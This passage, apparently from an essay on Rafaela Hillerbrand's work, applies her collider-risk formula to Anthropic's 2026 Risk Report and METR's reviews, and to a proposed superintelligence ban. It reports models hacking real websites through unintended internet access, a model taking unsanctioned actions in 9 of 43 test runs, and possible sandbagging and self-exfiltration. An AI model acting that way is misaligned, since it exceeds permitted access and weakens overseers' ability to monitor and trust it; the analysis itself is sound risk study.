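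This reply works for the pencil, and it also rebuts a popular defence of the LHC. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed joked that quantum mechanics gives the collider a minuscule chance of making dragons that might eat us. Johnson points out that the critics relied on a specific mechanism that physicists themselves had published, not on the idea that anything can happen. The reply is less helpful for experiments whose dangers are speculative but not absurd, because it gives no standard for how plausible a mechanism must be before it counts.

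The argument also applies to the paper that makes it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and people should take reports at face value. The estimate in their example is then 90% of one in a billion plus 10% of one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure. This calculation assumes that one in a million is the right answer if their method is sound, so it will not persuade someone who accepts the formula but doubts the numbers.

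The main difficulty is estimating P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" what value to give it, yet they call a value below 0.15% "overly bold". If nobody has much idea, a higher value needs an argument too. There is some reason to expect a low value, because a flaw in a proof of safety does not make the collider dangerous. A black hole would still have to form, survive, lose its charge, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly. Giddings and Mangano calculate that most would escape the Earth's gravity. If four of these conditions each had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of disaster would be one in 10,000, well below the 0.15% limit (about one in 650). These figures are invented, and the flaw might lie in the physics behind the conditions themselves, but they suggest that a value below the limit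 is plausible.

P(X|¬A) is also a subjective probability of a kind that Hillerbrand, writing alone a year later, would not accept as a basis for climate policy. The two positions are compatible if the formula is used to show what an experiment's defenders must establish, not to measure the risk, which is how the joint paper uses it for CERN. Used this way, it in effect places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, as the Wingspread statement does. But the proposer has to argue about probabilities, which maximin ignores. A summary of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) on the Oxford Martin School's website overstates the paper's conclusion by reporting that the LHC's risks are larger than the official estimates. The paper never estimates those risks, and Giddings and Mangano gave no probability either.

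### Responses from physicists and lawyers

CERN avoided probabilities on purpose. Johnson describes a 2008 talk at the laboratory by John Ellis, who co-wrote its safety report. When a listener remarked that Ellis had wisely not used the word "probability", he replied, "Absolutely." The listener explained that critics would multiply any figure, however small, by the number of people who might die. CERN's chief scientist had told officials to say that the probability was zero.

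At a conference in Oxford, the physicist Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Johnson, he meant the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if dangerous black holes were possible. That figure depends on a model of the star and the cosmic rays that strike it, and the chance of a mistake in the model is far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's design energy. In an early version, which Johnson quotes, they put the chance that the Earth would trap at least one black hole at under 16%. This figure is again conditional, because they assumed from the start that stable black holes exist.

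Johnson, a law professor, accepts the argument of Ord and colleagues and asks what a judge should do with it. Banning every experiment whose safety case might be wrong would end frontier research, and he says that on such reasoning people might "never leave the house again". But trusting the experimenters would leave the public with no protection. He proposes that courts examine whether the assessment rests on untested theory, whether the work was careful, whether the assessors were credulous or had a stake in the result, and whether anyone cheated. A court can investigate these things without deciding questions of physics. However, they bear only on P(¬A), the probability that the safety argument is unsound, so a judge who found the assessors careless would still not know how dangerous the collider was.

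The LHC has since run for years without any disaster, reaching nearly its full design energy in 2015. This is weak evidence against Ord and colleagues' argument, because the collider would almost certainly have run safely even if the risk had been one in a million. Tegmark and Bostrom's point that nobody would be around to record a failure also applies. Some disasters would also be slow. Giddings and Mangano estimate that a black hole in a world with one extra dimension might need 300,000 years to consume the Earth, although they rule that case out on other grounds.

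### Making safety arguments more reliable

The collider's measurements are more informative than the fact that everybody survived. Ord and colleagues recommend that assessors derive testable predictions, such as the frequency of smaller, more common accidents. The safety report's argument about strangelets could be tested in a similar way. It assumed that the hot debris of a collision would rarely stick together, and CERN says that the first heavy-ion data from the LHC confirmed the argument's key ingredients. But these data came from the machine whose safety was in question. Johnson sees the same problem with Hawking radiation, which the LHC itself might be the first to detect.

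Ord and colleagues put most weight on replication, which means having other people repeat the calculations and checking whether other theories and models independently give the same answer. They think such methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they share a mistake, the chance that both are flawed cannot be lower than that. Repeated checks have failed at CERN. In 2007 an LHC magnet unit burst during a test, and a laboratory director admitted that four engineering reviews had missed "some very simple balance of forces".

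Hillerbrand wrote about CERN again in *Ahead of Evidence* (2025), with her doctoral student Marianne van Panhuys. The work came out of Project B1 of the research unit Epistemology of the Large Hadron Collider, where Hillerbrand was a principal investigator. *Ahead of Evidence* is about epistemic risk, the risk of error that people take on when they rely on a claim or method. The errors here are wrong results in physics, not catastrophes. Philosophers have mostly looked for this risk at the end of an inquiry, when scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. In *Beyond the Risk of Error*, a talk on the same work, van Panhuys (2025) explains that the risk enters much earlier.

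They examine a search by ATLAS, one of the LHC's large experiments, for a rare event, the production of four top quarks. Before any statistical test, the physicists had to choose a model of how quarks turn into detected particles, which decay products to look for, and how strictly to filter the data. A stricter filter removes more false candidates but also loses more real ones. An early choice may have no visible effect until a later stage, and the effects of several choices can combine. This makes independence harder to achieve than *Probing the Improbable* suggests, because two groups that analyse the data separately but use the same simulation will share its mistakes.

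The last remedy is to split the assessors into two teams that criticise each other's work over several rounds. A "blue" team estimates the risk as objectively as it can, while a "red" team tries to show that the danger is real. Kent had called for a devil's advocate in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). He also described even a one-in-a-million chance of error there as "alarmingly high" when the possible result is global catastrophe.

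Five physicists from CERN's own theory division wrote its 2008 safety report. Johnson noted in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that CERN never presented the group as independent. A panel from CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed and endorsed the report, but the most detailed criticism that Johnson describes came from Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist with no official role. Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion", although he added that the community had a right to see the arguments. Ord and colleagues warn that people who expect a particular answer tend to build models that produce it.

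A red team would be hard to recruit, since about half the world's particle physicists work with CERN. CERN does routinely use organised criticism for other purposes. *Inductive risk meets engineering risk* (Van Panhuys and Jadreškić, 2026) describes how ATLAS uses technical reviews to decide collectively which risks to take when it designs and upgrades its detectors. For catastrophic risks, Kent wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to take part, and people to agree on an acceptable level of risk well before anyone proposed to run it. CERN published its report in 2008, when the collider was almost ready to start.

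## Artificial intelligence: her own writing, and what her arguments imply

Hillerbrand's publications on AI are about trust in machine learning results and ethical standards for particular systems. ITAS lists *Beyond Opacity*, a two-page paper from 2021 on epistemic risks in machine learning. It appeared in the proceedings of a symposium on opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a trained system arrives at its output. The list names no co-authors for any item, so it does not show whether she wrote the paper alone. ITAS also lists several lectures on the risks and opportunities of machine learning. None of the listed titles mentions catastrophic risk from AI or superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at most intellectual work), and it would be wrong to attribute a view on either to her.

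### Turning a value into a grade

Her most detailed work on AI is about how to put ethics guidelines into practice. These guidelines ask developers to respect values such as justice, but developers cannot program "justice" and inspectors cannot look for it. *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a group publication on Hillerbrand's list with Sebastian Hallensleben as first author, proposed breaking each value down into criteria, indicators and observables. Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand revised this scheme in *Implementing AI ethics* (2025). They added principles, which tell people how to act, because values only describe desirable states. The revised model is called VPCIO, after the initials of its five levels.

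Their main example is a robot that emergency crews send ahead of them into an area with dangerous radiation.

| Level | Entry for the robot |
|---|---|
| Value | Well-being |
| Principle | Beneficence, and under it enhancing autonomy |
| Criterion | Enhancing human decision-making |
| Indicator | Does the system encourage the user to make decisions? |
| Observable | One of seven answers, graded A to G |

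The robot gets an A if it gives its operator all the relevant information, does not steer the operator towards one option, and makes its suggestions as easy to reject as to accept. Assessors then combine the grades for the indicators into grades for the criteria, and those into a grade for the value.

Combining grades can hide a serious fault. In an invented case, the robot gets a D for its protection against attacks, where the assessors require at least a C. Well-being still gets a B if they let better grades elsewhere compensate, but it gets a D if they treat the C as a strict requirement. Martin and colleagues think the choice between these methods depends on what the system is used for. They imagine a robot that detects 95% of people in general but only 50% of people of colour, and argue that it should fail on justice as a whole because a missed person may die. For a face-swapping app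 with a similar bias, a lower grade and a clear warning might be enough. Both cases are fictional, so they illustrate the method but do not test it.

The two ways of combining grades resemble the two decision rules in her climate papers. Compensation works like expected utility, in which good outcomes offset bad ones, while a strict condition makes everything depend on the worst result, as maximin does. But the VPCIO model does not include the probability of a disaster. It also depends on an assessor being able to observe whatever matters, but the hardest questions about advanced AI concern behaviour that a system might conceal.

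### The collider argument applied to Anthropic's risk report

Hillerbrand has not applied the argument of *Probing the Improbable* to AI, so what follows is an inference from her joint work with Ord and Sandberg. A suitable case is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the maker of the Claude models assesses the danger from its own systems. The report came out on 14 August, covers the period to 15 July, and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The rating in February was very low. A model is misaligned, roughly, if something in its workings would lead it to act in ways that a fully informed, reasonable person would clearly object to.

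Anthropic considers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. For each kind of misalignment, it multiplies three quantities: the probability that it occurs, the harm it would do, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. Anthropic has already seen some misalignment, so for those kinds it relies on the harm being small and the safeguards working. For severe misalignment that nobody has detected, it relies mostly on the probability being low.

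Much of this depends on the report's Claim 1, that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities". A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains that Anthropic repeatedly reasons that it has looked for dangerous behaviour and not found it, which is reassuring only if the models could not have hidden it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Several layers of Anthropic's case could therefore fail together, unlike those in Giddings and Mangano's case about black holes.

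Some evidence is available about how well the company's monitoring works. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered only through a retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI, that its models had had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions during testing and had hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which a British government institute deliberately left internet access on. The model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the risk report. The institute noticed these actions, so they are poor evidence that models can act covertly. They are more direct evidence against the company's confident view that it already understood how its models misbehave.

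Anthropic made a rough correction of its own. As thezvi reports, its claims taken together implied a very low risk, and it chose "low" because of the added uncertainty. The formula from the collider paper gives an idea of how large such a correction might be. Anthropic's rating is a word, so the numbers have to be invented. Suppose the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is sound, the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1%. Then

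P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00109

or about 1 in 900, eleven times the original estimate. More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from the possible flaw. Even if Anthropic could show that the risk was zero whenever its argument was sound, the total would fall only to 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of a flaw would achieve much more, and bring the total down to about 1 in 1,700.

### Why METR agreed with a conclusion it thought poorly supported

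METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training.

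The formula combines these judgements. An inadequate argument means a high P(¬A), the chance of a flaw. Limited capabilities mean a low P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster given a flaw, because even a misaligned model might be unable to do catastrophic harm. Ord and colleagues complained that CERN's defenders had offered no argument about the chance of disaster given a flaw. METR offered one for AI, but without a number. The table applies the formula to invented values.

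| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Chance of disaster given a flaw | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 1% | About 1 in 900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | About 1 in 200 |

With weak models, even a 50% chance that the argument is flawed makes no difference. If more capable models raise the chance of disaster given a flaw to 1%, the same 50% chance of a flaw leaves a risk fifty times higher. METR's reassurance may therefore not last long. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

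METR's reason is not fully independent of Claim 1 either. Evaluators measure what a model can do by giving it tasks, and a model that deliberately did badly would appear less capable than it was. METR's agreement is still informative, since hiding a large ability across many tests is itself difficult, but it is weaker than separate evidence would be. The reviewers also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues write that its comments changed none of their conclusions.

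Physicists could compare their collider with billions of years of cosmic ray collisions, but AI developers have no comparable record. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control over AI "nascent". She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the coming months, partly because training may just have taught models to do well on the tests. Any figure for the chance of disaster given a flaw is therefore little more than a guess, so the formula is again more useful for showing what developers must argue than for measuring the risk.

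The correction is also of little use to people who already think the risk is high. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* adds that he means within ten years. His estimate does not contradict the report, which concerns the models of July 2026. Suppose somebody starts at 10% and allows a 10% chance that the reasoning behind this figure is wrong. If the risk in that case were 5%, the total would be 9.5%, and if it were 20%, the total would be 11%. A personal estimate like this probably already includes some allowance for error, so correcting it may count the same doubt twice. Such a person needs a rule for deciding what to do about a 10% risk.

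### A ban on superintelligence

One answer is to prohibit the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to do this in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that people could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause covers systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ operations, and would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter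 from the department.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won both houses, as the law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), but the bill will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January. In November, Reason magazine reported in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* that Casar's priority for the new Congress is a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

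The proposal resembles the Wingspread version of precaution, since legislators would act before anyone has established the danger and developers would have to show that their systems are safe. Hillerbrand has not commented on it, but her objections from 2009 are easy to apply. Legislators who followed maximin would ignore any evidence that the worst case is unlikely. They would also ignore the benefits lost under a ban, such as medicines that more capable systems might help discover, without which some people who are ill now would die.

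This objection is weaker here than for climate policy, because people already know how to supply clean water, but nobody knows which diseases a superintelligence would cure, or when. The benefits of building a superintelligence are about as speculative as the dangers, so she could not object that a ban gives up a certain benefit to prevent an uncertain harm. Her caveat about the end of human life, in note 20, weakens the objection further. But she does not endorse maximin for such cases in that note, and the caveat may not cover every outcome that Sanders and Casar want to prevent, since people could survive disempowerment.

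Supporters of a ban do not need maximin, because they can appeal to expected losses. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 million lives, and even a risk of 1 in 900 is an expected loss of about 9 million. Nobody can reverse extinction, but Congress could repeal a ban if superintelligence later turned out to be safe. Most of the benefits would then only be delayed, though they would come too late for some people. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, and one of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. People who sign such statements are not a representative sample of their profession, but they describe a danger in their own field, so supporters can point to more than a bare possibility, unlike in the case of dropping a pencil.

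Opponents can reply that an American ban may not remove the worst outcome. If a developer in another country builds superintelligence anyway, the worst case is the same with or without the law, and maximin gives no reason to pass it. The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, but could not guarantee that either would work. Advanced AI might also protect people from other threats to human survival, such as an engineered pandemic. Both banning it and building it could then lead to extinction, and precaution would rule out every option, which is the failure Hillerbrand and Ghil described in 2008.

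How much benefit the bill would sacrifice depends heavily on its definitions. Leading models passed 10²⁵ training operations some years ago, and today's systems arguably match people across a broad range of tasks. The benefits of such systems are no longer speculative, and METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, so Hillerbrand's objection keeps most of its original force. It is much weaker against a ban that covers only systems able to end human life. Casar's narrower ban might avoid much of the lost benefit, but he would have to show that stopping AI from building better AI is enough to prevent the worst outcome.
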